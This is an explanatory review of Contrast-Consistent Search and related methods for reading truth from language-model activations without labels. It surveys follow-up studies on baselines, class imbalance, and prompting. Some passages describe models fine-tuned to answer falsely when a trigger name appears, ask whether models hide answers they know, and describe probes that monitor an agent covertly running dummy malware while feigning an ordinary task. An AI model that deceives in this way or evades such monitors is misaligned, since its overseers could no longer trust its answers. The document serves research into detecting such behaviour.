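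Easy tasks also allow shortcuts. On film reviews, a probe could detect whether the answer word matches the tone of the words in the review. This works for "I loved this movie" but fails for "This film is a wonderful cure for insomnia." Most reviews are not ironic, so a probe using this shortcut could score about as well as one that detects which answer is correct.

None of this particularly favours CCS. In Schouten and Bloem's tests at the answer word, CCS, TPC and the two exact methods were all near chance on COPA and on RTE, which asks whether one text implies another, but all scored 94% on Amazon reviews. Scores varied by about 40 points with the difficulty of the task, but by at most three points between methods.

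Fitting a separate probe to each dataset made little difference. A single CCS probe trained on all ten datasets averaged 71.5%, compared with 71.2% for separate probes, although T0 scored seven points higher with the single probe. Roger also found no significant loss from training one probe on all the datasets that a model can solve.

The experiment with very small training sets makes CCS look better than it is, because Burns and colleagues used the prompt phrasing with the highest zero-shot accuracy for each model and dataset, and finding that phrasing requires labels. The published curves cover only CCS, so they don't show that it needs less data than TPC or BSS.

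### Balanced answers

Burns and colleagues balanced every dataset so that each of the two answers is correct half the time. In *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023), Angsten and Hays argue that this balancing hides a weakness in the normalization. They noticed the problem while trying to replicate the original study.

Every contrast pair has one true and one false text, so the texts as a whole are always balanced, but the correct answers may not be. If "yes" is correct for 90% of questions, then 90% of the "yes" texts are true and 90% of the "no" texts are false. The mean of the "yes" group then contains part of the truth direction, and the mean of the "no" group contains the opposite part. Subtracting each group's mean removes the effect of the answer word, as intended, but also removes some of the difference between true and false.

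Suppose a difference vector's projection onto the truth direction is +2 if "yes" is correct and −2 if "no" is correct, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what remains after normalization.

| Questions with answer "yes" | Projection if "yes" is correct | Projection if "no" is correct | Variance due to truth | Accuracy with a threshold of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +2.0 | −2.0 | 4.00 | 98% |
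| 70% | +1.2 | −2.8 | 3.36 | 92% |
| 80% | +0.8 | −3.2 | 2.56 | 83% |
| 90% | +0.4 | −3.6 | 1.44 | 69% |
| 100% | 0 | – | 0 | 50% |

Accuracy falls even though the probe's direction is exactly right, because the larger group is so close to zero that noise pushes many of its members across zero. When 90% of the answers are "yes", the probe's 69% accuracy is worse than the 90% from always answering "yes". Because the two groups remain four units apart, AUROC along the same direction would stay at 99.8% in every row except the last, where it is undefined.

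The variance column shows that truth accounts for about a third as much variance with 90% "yes" answers as it does in balanced data, so another feature can more easily become the top principal component. CCS has a similar problem because its probe becomes less confident. Each pair in this example stays perfectly consistent, since subtracting the two means shifts its texts by equal amounts in opposite directions. But a probe with a weight of 3 on truth would give the two texts probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 in balanced data. With 90% "yes" answers, it gives 0.65 and 0.35 on nine questions out of ten. A probe on a competing feature that is still balanced would then have a lower loss.

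Angsten and Hays tested the effect of class imbalance on some of the original models and datasets by dropping questions with one of the two answers. On IMDB, both accuracy and AUROC fell considerably once the split reached 20/80. The fall in AUROC suggests that CCS found a worse direction, since a misplaced threshold would have lowered only the accuracy. On RTE, the decline was less pronounced and became considerable at 10/90. They found CCS surprisingly robust on some datasets.

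These measurements are of CCS, but Angsten and Hays argue that the conclusion also applies to TPC and BSS. In one of their diagrams, a third of the answers are "yes", and normalization moves one pair in three to the wrong side, so accuracy is 66.7% even with the right direction. If all the answers are the same, they expect every method in the original study to score 50%. The argument is convincing because all the methods use the same normalized activations. It fits Canavan and colleagues' result for maths problems whose solutions were all correct, but not their result for problems whose solutions were all incorrect.

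Balanced data therefore raised the accuracy of both CCS and its baselines. K-means might be less affected by unbalanced answers, since its boundary lies midway between the two cluster centres. In the row with 90% "yes" answers, that boundary would be at −1.6, and accuracy would return to 98% if k-means found the two groups. Emmons's proposal to set the threshold by clustering could also help most when answers are unbalanced.

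Angsten and Hays doubt that the original experiments were fully unsupervised, because researchers need labels to know that a dataset is balanced. They give the example of asking a model whether each of many proposed plans would be catastrophic for humanity. Hopefully the answer would nearly always be "no", but the dataset for CCS would then be severely imbalanced.

Soon after the original paper appeared, one reader raised another concern, that normalization may not fully remove the answer word. Suppose a feature is +1 for "yes" texts and −1 for "no" texts, except that it has the wrong sign in a random tenth of each group. The group means are 0.8 and −0.8. After subtraction, most "yes" texts are at 0.2 and most "no" texts at −0.2, so the sign still reveals the answer word 90% of the time. A probe that followed this feature would answer "yes" to 81% of questions regardless of their content.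 It would score 50% on balanced data, where the failure is obvious, but 75% on data with 90% "yes" answers. CCS has some protection that TPC lacks, because the feature puts both texts on the same side of zero in 18% of pairs, which violates the consistency rule. The original results show little sign of this problem.

### Models trained to answer questions

GPT-J is the only one of the six original models that is purely autoregressive. It predicts each token from the ones before it, as most of today's large language models do. The other five have an encoder, in which each token's activation can also depend on later tokens.

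Four of the six models had extra training on labelled tasks: T0 on most of the test datasets, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on natural language inference, and UnifiedQA on question answering, including BoolQ.

UnifiedQA is T5 with further training on question answering, so comparing the two gives a rough measure of what such training contributes. The figures below come from the version of the original table that Emmons quotes, and the last column is calculated from them.

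| Method | T5 | UnifiedQA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 71.5 | 82.1 | 10.6 |
| BSS | 69.7 | 79.3 | 9.6 |
| TPC | 66.7 | 78.3 | 11.6 |

All three methods gain about ten points from further training, several times more than the gain from replacing TPC with CCS. In the other version of the table, BSS gains 12.6 points and TPC 10.5, so further training doesn't mainly benefit CCS in either version. But it doesn't guarantee good results, since CCS reaches only 62.1% on RoBERTa.

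Burns and colleagues also tried CCS on DeBERTa without the inference training, using Amazon reviews and a prompt with the answer word in the middle. CCS scored 93.7%, almost the same as with the training. This is good evidence that CCS does not depend on the extra training, but it comes from only one dataset, which is among the easiest.

On GPT-J, CCS, BSS and TPC all average around 60% accuracy. A labelled probe averages 78.1%, so the activations contain much more information than any of these three methods recovers. The datasets were balanced, so unbalanced answers can't explain the gap. Including more models like GPT-J would probably have lowered the original average for every unsupervised probe, but the differences between those probes might have changed little.

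Bashkansky and colleagues investigated why CCS performs poorly on autoregressive models. They improved its performance, replicating earlier work by Belrose and Mallen, and also studied the effect of including several worked examples in the prompt. Schouten and Bloem got accurate CCS probes on Llama-2-7b, which is also autoregressive, so reading from left to right does not by itself prevent CCS from working. Their probes used a middle layer, whereas Burns and colleagues used GPT-J's last layer.

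### What happens if more text follows the answer?

The texts in the original experiments usually end with the answer, which lets researchers use the same prompts for zero-shot prompting. But if CCS found a general feature of true text, it should also work when a few more words follow the answer.

Roger tested this by adding suffixes to the prompts. On GPT-J's last layer, adding a full stop changed nothing. Adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much less accurate, but a labelled probe on the same activations was as accurate as before. Eight layers earlier, these suffixes reduced CCS's accuracy less. On UnifiedQA, the suffixes had no effect at either depth.

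Roger offers a tentative explanation. GPT-J's last layer at the last token mainly has to help predict the next token. Right after an answer, that prediction may depend on whether the answer was correct, but after "Mark for this question:" it depends on other things too. Earlier layers may hold more general information that is later discarded. UnifiedQA's encoder passes its output to a decoder, so the encoder's last layer has to keep such information.

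Roger was unsure why the labelled probe still worked. Perhaps the last layer still represents truth, but less prominently. A labelled probe can find a direction even if it has little variance, while CCS tends to settle on a more prominent one. If so, TPC should fail too, but Roger did not include it in this test.

TPC's failures at the full stop in Schouten and Bloem's tests suggest that token position can affect the ranking. Burns and colleagues always ended the text with the answer, which may have made PCA look closer to CCS than it would on more varied text. This is the choice of theirs most likely to have put CCS at a disadvantage, although Schouten and Bloem's exact methods did just as well at the full stop.

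"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" used the last layer by default, which probably also lowered the scores. It reports that CCS works better on the middle layers of T5 and UnifiedQA than on the last ones. Its results by layer cover CCS and labelled probes but not the clustering methods, TPC and BSS, so we can't tell whether better layers would have widened or closed the gap between CCS and clustering.

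### How much does the sign choice add?

Burns and colleagues use the test labels to choose each probe's sign, so even random guessing would score above 50% on average.

For random guesses on n balanced questions, accuracy has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). Taking the higher of the accuracy and its complement adds the average distance from 50%, which for a bell curve is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations:

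average gain ≈ 0.8 × 1/(2√n) = 0.4/√n

Nine of the datasets have 400 test questions, so pure guessing gains 0.4/√400 = 0.02 over 50% and averages 52%. On COPA, which has 200 test questions, it averages about 53%. With 400 questions, a score of 75% is ten standard deviations above chance, so guessing would practically never reach it.

The rule adds a little to results near chance and almost nothing to better ones. A probe that usually answers 60% of questions correctly would have to score four standard deviations lower before the other sign did better. CCS, TPC and BSS all benefit from the rule in the same way, so it can't explain the differences between them. Prompting and labelled probes don't need it and gain nothing.

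For someone with no labels, the missing sign is a more serious problem than these two points suggest. If they guess it wrong, an accuracy of 71% becomes 29%. PCA carries the same risk.

### Why do untrained probes reach 75%?

Roger found that random probes averaged about 75% on some easy datasets. As in his other tests, he used only UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets that a labelled probe can solve. The sign choice explains about two of the 25 points above chance, and the rest must come from structure in the normalized activations.

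A random direction picks up a little of every feature, and features with more variance have more influence on the projection. Let R be the variance that truth contributes to the difference vectors, divided by the total variance of everything else. If that other variance is spread over many directions and the projections roughly follow bell curves, then random directions with the better sign have an

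average accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(√R)/π

The number of dimensions cancels out. The average accuracy is 53% if R is 0.01, 60% if R is 1/9, and 75% if R is 1, when truth accounts for half of the variance in the difference vectors. Real activations won't fit these assumptions exactly, but the calculation shows that truth has to account for a large share of the variance for untrained probes to do so well.

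It also helps explain why PCA comes so close to CCS. If truth contributes as much variance as all other features combined, no other direction is likely to have more, and TPC should find truth easily. A dataset on which random probes average 75% is therefore poorly suited to testing whether the CCS loss has an advantage.

Roger concluded that CCS beats random probes, but not by a huge margin. Burns disagreed in the comments, because going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate fivefold, from 25% to 5%. Roger's conclusion does understate a gain of that size, but the fivefold figure applies to datasets where CCS is nearly perfect. In the wider comparison by Fry and colleagues, random probes averaged 63.9% accuracy, CCS 71.1% and PCA 73.1%. CCS therefore made only about a fifth fewer errors than random probes, and PCA about a quarter fewer.

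Burns was not surprised that random probes do well on UnifiedQA and on datasets like IMDB, where truth should be especially prominent, but he doubted that they do well on most models and datasets. Fry and colleagues' lower average partly supports this doubt. Burns also agreed with Roger that future studies should use random probes as a baseline instead of 50%.

Anthropic applies a similar idea to prompting in a benchmark of unsupervised methods. One baseline is a prompt whose worked examples have random labels, and the ceiling is a prompt with correct labels. The random labels show how much the format of the examples helps on its own, just as a random probe shows how much preparing the activations helps.

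### A figure from the training data

The first figure in the original paper includes a histogram of the probabilities that CCS assigns to "yes" on COPA, using UnifiedQA. Most are close to 0 or 1, so the probe appears to have found a feature with the logical structure of truth. Burns told Roger that the figure showed results on the training questions, which the paper did not mention at first. Burns acknowledged the omission, and the caption now names the training split.

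Roger reproduced the histogram for both training and test questions. The test version has an additional bump around 0.5, which comes from contradictory pairs rather than from texts that each get a probability near 0.5. For example, a pair in which both texts get 0.95 ends up at exactly 0.5. COPA is also the smallest dataset, with only 300 training questions, so overfitting is more likely there than on the others.

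The figure affects how one interprets the accuracy tables, but not the accuracies themselves, which come from test questions. The CCS loss is meant to produce confident and consistent probabilities, while PCA is not, so a histogram from the training data makes the loss look more successful than it is on new questions.

### Errors in the code

Roger also warns that both original code releases, an archive and an online repository, contain major bugs, and he recommends his own corrected version or EleutherAI's. His version differs only slightly from the archive. With it, CCS still reaches 92% on the datasets that UnifiedQA can solve, so the bugs don't explain the method's success on that model.

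These normalization errors could still matter for a gap of one or two points. Normalizing the data before splitting them gives every probe a little information about the average test question but none about the answers, so this error should help all the probes about equally. The incorrect scaling is more worrying for the ranking. Angsten and Hays leave rescaling out of their explanation because they consider it irrelevant to CCS. If they are right, the scaling error could change TPC's results but not CCS's, which would fit the differences between the two published versions of the table.

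### Variation between phrasings

Burns and colleagues also claim that CCS halves sensitivity to prompt wording. Across phrasings of the same questions, accuracy has an average standard deviation of 6.9 points for zero-shot prompting, 6.1 for calibrated prompting and 3.2 for CCS. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because CCS trains on all the phrasings together, while prompting handles each one separately.

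TPC and BSS also train on all the phrasings and achieve much of the same reduction. The table uses calibrated prompting as the baseline. Where it gives two values, they come from the two versions of the paper.

| Method | Standard deviation across phrasings | Share of CCS's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated prompting | 6.1 | – |
| TPC | 4.1 or 4.7 | 69% or 48% |
| BSS | 3.7 or 4.3 | 83% or 62% |
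| CCS | 3.2 | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 2.4 | 128% |

PCA therefore achieves at least half, or very nearly half, of the improvement over prompting. Even a labelled probe varies by 2.4 points, so some phrasings probably make the answer harder to read from the activations with any method.

A small spread across phrasings can be a sign of low accuracy. On GPT-J, CCS varies by only 2.5 points, less than on UnifiedQA, because its accuracy is close to chance on many datasets and has little room to vary. The sign choice may narrow the spread further, since it turns any score below 50% into one above it. Burns and colleagues describe a range of 8 to 13 phrasings per dataset, but their appendix lists only five for QNLI, a question-answering dataset, and a standard deviation from five values is imprecise.

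### A checklist for a fair comparison

A new comparison between CCS and its baselines could avoid most of these problems if the researchers:

- use identical contrast pairs and normalization for every method, and report results with and without rescaling;
- choose the layer separately for each method by a rule that needs no labels, or report all layers;
- include an autoregressive model without extra training on question answering;
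- read activations at the answer and also after a few further words;
- vary the share of "yes" answers, and report AUROC as well as accuracy;
- include datasets on which random probes score close to 52%, where a better objective has more room to help;
- fix each probe's sign on a few labelled questions outside the test set;
- report every seed, and mark the one that the lowest loss would select;
- publish each method's answers to individual questions, so that others can test whether a gap of one or two points is more than noise;
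- draw all figures from test questions.

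## How does it compare with labelled probes and with prompting?

On the original data, CCS is on average four percentage points more accurate than calibrated prompting and 12.5 points less accurate than a labelled probe (logistic regression). The accuracies below are from Burns and colleagues. The last column, calculated from them, shows how much of the gap CCS closes between calibrated prompting and logistic regression.

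| Model | Zero-shot | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Logistic regression | Share of gap covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 | −14% |
| DeBERTa | 68.6 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 | 22% |
| GPT-J | 53.2 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 | 26% |
| T5 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 | 49% |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 | 18% |
| Mean of these five | 62.8 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 | 24% |
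| T0 | 87.9 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 | – |

Most of CCS's average lead over prompting comes from T5, where it is almost 13 points ahead. Across the other four models in the mean, the lead averages just under two points. CCS does worse than prompting on RoBERTa, but the prompting result there comes from a model with extra labelled training on textual inference. TPC's mean is one or two points below that of CCS, which gives it between half and nearly three-quarters of CCS's lead over calibrated prompting.

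Training one CCS probe on all ten datasets raises its share of the gap on UnifiedQA from 18% to 47%, but lowers accuracy on RoBERTa from 62.1% to 60.1%.

After labelled training on most of these datasets, T0's calibrated output is exactly as accurate as the labelled probe. CCS is 13 points less accurate than both. When a model has already learned to output the right answers, a probe trained without labels can easily be less accurate than the model's own output.

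### Why calibrate the prompts?

Suppose a model gives "positive" a higher log probability than "negative" by 3 and 2.5 on two favourable reviews, and by 1 and 0.5 on two unfavourable ones. It ranks all four reviews correctly, but without calibration it answers "positive" every time and scores 50%. Requiring a margin of 2 before answering "positive" makes all four answers right.

Normalization gives CCS a correction similar to calibration by removing any constant preference for one answer word from the probe's input. Comparing CCS with uncalibrated prompting would therefore give only CCS the benefit of such a correction. Calibration raises the average accuracy of prompting by 4.4 points, about half of CCS's 8.4-point lead over uncalibrated prompting.

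### When the output is a poor guide

CCS scored 93.7% when Burns and colleagues tested it on DeBERTa without its inference training, even though the model's output contained little information about the answer. The answer word is in the middle of the prompt, so the model's prediction at the last token has no obvious connection with the answer.

The prompting baseline measures the model's preference for "positive" over "negative" at the last token of each text in a contrast pair, subtracts one preference from the other and calibrates the difference. It scored 71.6%. Unlike ordinary prompting, this baseline uses contrast pairs, so the pairs alone can't explain CCS's 22-point lead. But PCA might have done just as well on these Amazon reviews, and the baseline reads the model's output at a position where nobody would normally look for an answer.

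The prefix of absurd answers is a more natural test. On film reviews, UnifiedQA's most likely outputs without the prefix are the two answer words, but adding it shifts probability from them to irrelevant tokens. Many of these tokens are numbers, apparently because several of the absurd answers are numbers. The prefix doesn't affect the labelled probe, which scores 89.8% without it and 90.1% with it.

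Averaged over the five models, the prefix increases CCS's lead over calibrated prompting from 4.0 to 5.8 points. The lead grows only on T5 and UnifiedQA. It shrinks on the other three models, and on GPT-J and RoBERTa the prefix makes prompting more accurate. CCS is a useful alternative when the model's output is wrong, but a user without labels may not know when that is the case.

### Could prompting use an earlier layer?

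CCS can use activations from any layer, whereas prompting normally uses only the last. If later layers turn a correct answer into a wrong one, a probe on a middle layer will be more accurate than the model's output, even if the probe's training objective contributes nothing.

An early-exit baseline can test this. It applies the model's final output step to the activation at an intermediate layer, skipping the layers between, to produce a next-word prediction. It needs no probe, training or sign choice, because the output step already connects particular directions with particular words.

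Bashkansky and colleagues added early-exit baselines to the original CCS experiments to find where CCS adds value, replicating work by Halawi and colleagues. These baselines are a better control than ordinary prompting for isolating what the probe contributes. If early exit matches CCS at the same layer, CCS's advantage over prompting came from the layer. If CCS is still ahead, its direction is better than the one the model's output step uses.

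### Why do probes and outputs disagree?

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, a talk about a paper of the same name, Casper (2023) describes a common pattern in which a model's output is about 70% accurate and a probe on the same model is about 75% accurate. One possible explanation is that the model "knows" the answer to the extra 5% of questions but outputs something false. He and his co-authors tested this by plotting the probability that the output gives to the right answer to each question against the probability that the probe gives it.

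*Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) reports few questions on which the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong. There should be many if models were hiding answers. In most disagreements, the probe or the output was uncertain. The paper attributes the disagreements mostly to different prediction pathways.

Casper thinks the probe probably does better because of calibration. When a calibrated probe gives a probability of 0.7, it is right about 70% of the time, which takes more than choosing a good threshold. The probe becomes calibrated by training on many examples of the task, while the model answers without any. When the researchers trained the model itself on examples from the same dataset, its output beat the probe.

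He adds that in unpublished experiments, the fine-tuned model was also more accurate than probes trained with a contrast-consistency objective instead of labels. Only the fine-tuned model had labels in that comparison, so it is little help in choosing a method when there are none. It does show that labels can achieve more than logistic regression does, because one can also use them to improve the model's output. Combining a probe with the output worked better than either alone, so their errors must differ to some extent.

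### When is a labelled probe the right comparison?

Logistic regression trains on correct answers to questions from the same dataset as the test. CCS was designed for cases where those answers aren't available, so logistic regression can't replace it there. The 83.7% is an estimate of how much a linear probe could extract.

Labels can also be wrong. If people answer 80% of a set of questions correctly and share the same misconceptions about the rest, a probe that perfectly predicts their labels is only 80% accurate. CCS avoids this problem during training, though it still uses labels to choose the sign.

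A labelled probe can still show that the activations contain answers that unsupervised probes miss, but only if it is tested on questions it wasn't trained on. Farquhar and colleagues found that logistic regression solved DBpedia on T5-11B, where the unsupervised methods failed, but they measured its accuracy on its own training questions. When each activation has 1,024 dimensions, a probe trained on the joined pair has 2,048 weights, enough to fit almost any labelling of up to about 2,000 questions. The labelled probe's 16-point lead over CCS on GPT-J is better evidence, because Burns and colleagues tested both probes on questions not used to train them.

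A realistic comparison would use a labelled probe trained on questions that people can answer reliably and tested on questions they can't. The probe's training labels would be correct, but the training questions would be of a different kind from the test questions.

### Models trained to make mistakes

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test of this kind by fine-tuning language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name is "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In the sentiment task, he calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. The experiments covered 12 datasets and eight base models: six sizes of Pythia from 410 million to 12 billion parameters,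 Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice, where the model is truthful, and tested them on prompts with Bob. In the harder version, they trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. For addition questions, for example, difficulty depends on the size of the smaller number.

They scored each probe by the share of a performance gap it recovers:

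(AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. Averaged over datasets, the floor in the harder version is an AUROC of 0.53 and the ceiling is 0.87. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would recover half the gap.

| Probe | Truthful to untruthful | Easy truthful to hard untruthful |
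|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| TPC | 66% | 54% |

The first five probes in the table use labels. Difference in means takes the direction from the average activation of false examples to that of true ones. The third to fifth probes read the end of the prompt instead of a contrast pair, so the first two are the proper comparison for CCS and TPC.

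All the labelled probes do better than the two unsupervised ones, CCS and TPC, even when the prompts change from easy and truthful to hard and untruthful. In the harder version, the best labelled probe reaches an AUROC of 0.79 and CCS about 0.71, so labels from the wrong kind of question helped more here than the CCS objective. CCS and TPC tie on average in both versions but differ on individual datasets. In the harder version, CCS recovers 93% of the gap on sentiment and TPC 82%, while on addition CCS recovers 73% and TPC 92%.

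The experiment may overstate how well the unsupervised probes perform, because it uses labels from Alice's questions to fix their signs. That is fair when easy labels exist, but a user who has them could also train a labelled probe.

### Does training without labels help at all?

One advantage of CCS should be that it can train directly on the questions of interest, since it doesn't need their answers. Mallen and colleagues tried this by training on all the examples, easy and hard, with both names, and they even used correct answers to choose the sign. On Bob's hard questions, CCS then recovered 15% of the gap and TPC recovered 36%, compared with 54% for each when trained without the hard, untruthful prompts.

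Mallen and colleagues conclude that the methods get no direct benefit from being unsupervised. One possible reason is that the mixed data contain more features for a probe to find. For example, one text in each pair matches the model's own output and the other doesn't, just as one is correct and the other isn't. The matching text is the correct one on Alice's prompts, but often not on Bob's.

However, labelled probes on later layers sometimes learned to predict what the model would say, and so gave Bob's wrong answers. The unsupervised methods, CCS and TPC, rarely did this. Their performance on Alice's easy questions was also a good guide to their performance on Bob's hard ones, which was less true of labelled probes. Since TPC shares these advantages, they can't come from the CCS loss.

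Choosing the right layer can reduce the problem for labelled probes. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer where a probe achieves at least 95% of its best gain over chance on the training distribution. For example, if the best AUROC is 0.90 and chance is 0.50, they take the first layer that reaches 0.88. Choosing a layer this way requires no labels from Bob's prompts.

Prompt wording also matters more for the unsupervised probes. On Mistral-7B, Mallen and colleagues replaced a single prompt template with a mixture of at least ten per dataset. Logistic regression on contrast pairs still recovered 83% of the gap, but TPC recovered only 6% and CCS recovered none of it. Ending every prompt by asking whether the statement is factually correct raised TPC to 64% and CCS to 52%. Burns and colleagues had also mixed phrasings, but they normalized the activations separately for each one, which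 may have protected CCS.

Which of the two unsupervised methods does better can depend on how the researchers trained the models. In the main experiments, they updated a small set of added weights. When they updated all the weights instead, CCS recovered 58% of the gap and TPC recovered 50%. Logistic regression on contrast pairs still recovered more, at 69%.

### Earlier work on labelled truth probes

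Several of these comparisons build on work by Marks and Tegmark, who study labelled probes on simple true and false statements. According to Mallen and colleagues, Marks and Tegmark found that the difference in means is more robust to changes in the data than other labelled probes. The table above partly supports this, since the performance of the difference in means drops less than that of logistic regression when the questions get harder.

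According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that CCS sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth, and that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has identified truth. Labels don't guarantee it either, as the labelled probes that followed Bob show, but they do exclude any feature that disagrees with the correct answers in the training data.

### The alternatives in 2026

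When Canavan and colleagues published their comparison in February 2026, users without labels had options besides zero-shot prompting. One was internal coherence maximization, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025. It searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. With small training sets, fine-tuning a model on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning it on correct ones. The method applies consistency to a model's outputs, whereas CCS applies it to activations.

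Canavan and colleagues tested a related method that needs less compute, called bootstrapped few-shot prompting. The model labels some examples, which serve as worked examples in the prompts for the next round of labelling. After several rounds, the latest labels go into the final prompt. In earlier tests by some of the same researchers, this produced labels about as accurate as those from internal coherence maximization.

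The table shows the main methods in the comparison.

| Method | What it reads | Labels it trains on or sees |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Output | None |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompting | Output | The model's own earlier answers |
| CCS and PCA | Activations | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Activations | Correct labels for comparisons of numbers |
| CCS with easy labels | Activations | Correct labels for comparisons of numbers |
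| Few-shot prompting with correct labels | Output | Correct labels for the task |
| Supervised probe | Activations | Correct labels for the task |

The easy-to-hard probe is given a more extreme version of Mallen and colleagues' test. It is trained on Marks and Tegmark's dataset of statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested on political statements, computer commands or solutions to maths problems. Adding other simple datasets to its training made little difference in preliminary tests.

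All the models were pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 with no further training as assistants. They had to judge each statement without writing out any reasoning first.

### Distractors affect prompting and labelled probes too

In one task, the model sees a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem, and Canavan and colleagues add a distractor to one of the two at random. They tried three distractors on the 8-billion-parameter model:

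- When a professor's stated answer agreed with one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points.
- When one solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops, most methods stayed within five points of their normal accuracy.
- When one solution was in the past or future tense, most stayed within two points.

The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion is the most prominent of these features to the model, which fits the earlier results on Alice's opinion. But prompting and transfer from easy labels have the same weakness, so it isn't specific to CCS or to unsupervised probes.

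A second dataset contains comments from a news site, some toxic and some sexually explicit. When the prompt was about sexual explicitness, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave labels that matched toxicity at least about as well as explicitness. On the politicians' statements, however, bootstrapped prompting followed political leaning instead of accuracy, as did the easy-to-hard probe, CCS and PCA. The best method therefore depends on the distractor, which a user without labels may not know about.

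### A case where transfer clearly wins

The largest advantage for easy labels came from a test with computer commands. Each example is a sequence of ten commands from an AI agent, GPT-4o mini. In a malicious sequence, the agent downloads and runs a dummy malware file while pretending to do an ordinary task. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. The last two are more realistic for monitoring an agent, since attacks are normally rare.

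When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, the easy-to-hard probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. No other method without correct labels for the task exceeded 0.75 on either model. The easy-to-hard probe never trains on the commands, so their imbalance can't affect it.

On the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, the probe trained on easy labels reached only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 if its training data happened to be balanced.

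These figures may measure more than the detection of malicious behaviour. At least one command came from a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A method could therefore raise its score by detecting differences between the two models' commands. This is less likely for a probe trained on comparisons of numbers, though it could still happen by accident.

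### Questions with no correct answer

A useful method should also be less confident when a question has no objective answer. Canavan and colleagues tested this on the 70-billion-parameter model with a mix of maths solutions and political opinions. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect solutions low scores and opinions intermediate scores.

They measured how much of the variation in scores comes from the maths problems. Let G be the scores on maths and P those on political opinions, with means μ_G and μ_P. The relative confidence is:

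½Var(G) / (½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²)

If the maths scores are +1 or −1 equally often and every opinion gets 0, the relative confidence is 100%. If the opinions also get +1 or −1 equally often, it is 50%. If both sets vary this much but their means are four units apart, it falls to 10%, because the scores depend mainly on which dataset a question came from.

Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths problems, but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. CCS largely separated the maths problems from the opinions. That distinction is a consistent feature within a pair only if the model combines it with the answer word. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the maths solutions well but was too confident about the opinions. A supervised probe did much better, but its training included a target of 0.5 for every opinion, which identified the questions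 with no correct answer.

Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is artificial, and the large difference between its two halves made it easier for a method to sort by source. CCS's failure is still informative because the confidence loss rewards extreme probabilities on every question, including those with no answer.

### Can CCS improve a labelled probe?

The researchers also combined the two approaches by training a probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the target questions and a supervised loss on the number comparisons. The easy labels should exclude directions unrelated to truth, and the CCS loss should favour directions prominent in the target data. If this worked, CCS could supplement labels even where it can't replace them.

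Another combination, which doesn't use the CCS loss, starts from the top 128 or 256 principal components, or from the same number of probes with random directions. It gives much more weight to those with a higher AUROC on the easy questions. A component with an AUROC of 0.9, for example, gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

These combinations sometimes did better than their component methods, but none was reliable across all the tests. Canavan and colleagues therefore found no setting in which adding the CCS loss solves the problem of labels from the wrong kind of question. Their study leaves out methods that fine-tune the model, so it doesn't compare CCS with the full version of internal coherence maximization.

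### Which models do these results cover?

The accuracies in the original table are for models available in 2022. Mallen and colleagues' results come from models with at most 12 billion parameters. Llama 3.1, released in 2024, is the newest model family in the comparisons of CCS with prompting and labelled probes described here. Canavan and colleagues ran only some of their tests on its 70-billion-parameter version.

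Canavan and colleagues chose pretrained models because further training as an assistant already uses human labels. However, most people use models that have had such training, and many of those models reason at length before answering. Reasoning could make a model's output much more accurate on maths problems, which would make prompting a far stronger baseline than the immediate answers that Canavan and colleagues measured. It would also give a probe more text to read, and the last token before the answer might then contain information that is absent when the model has to answer immediately.
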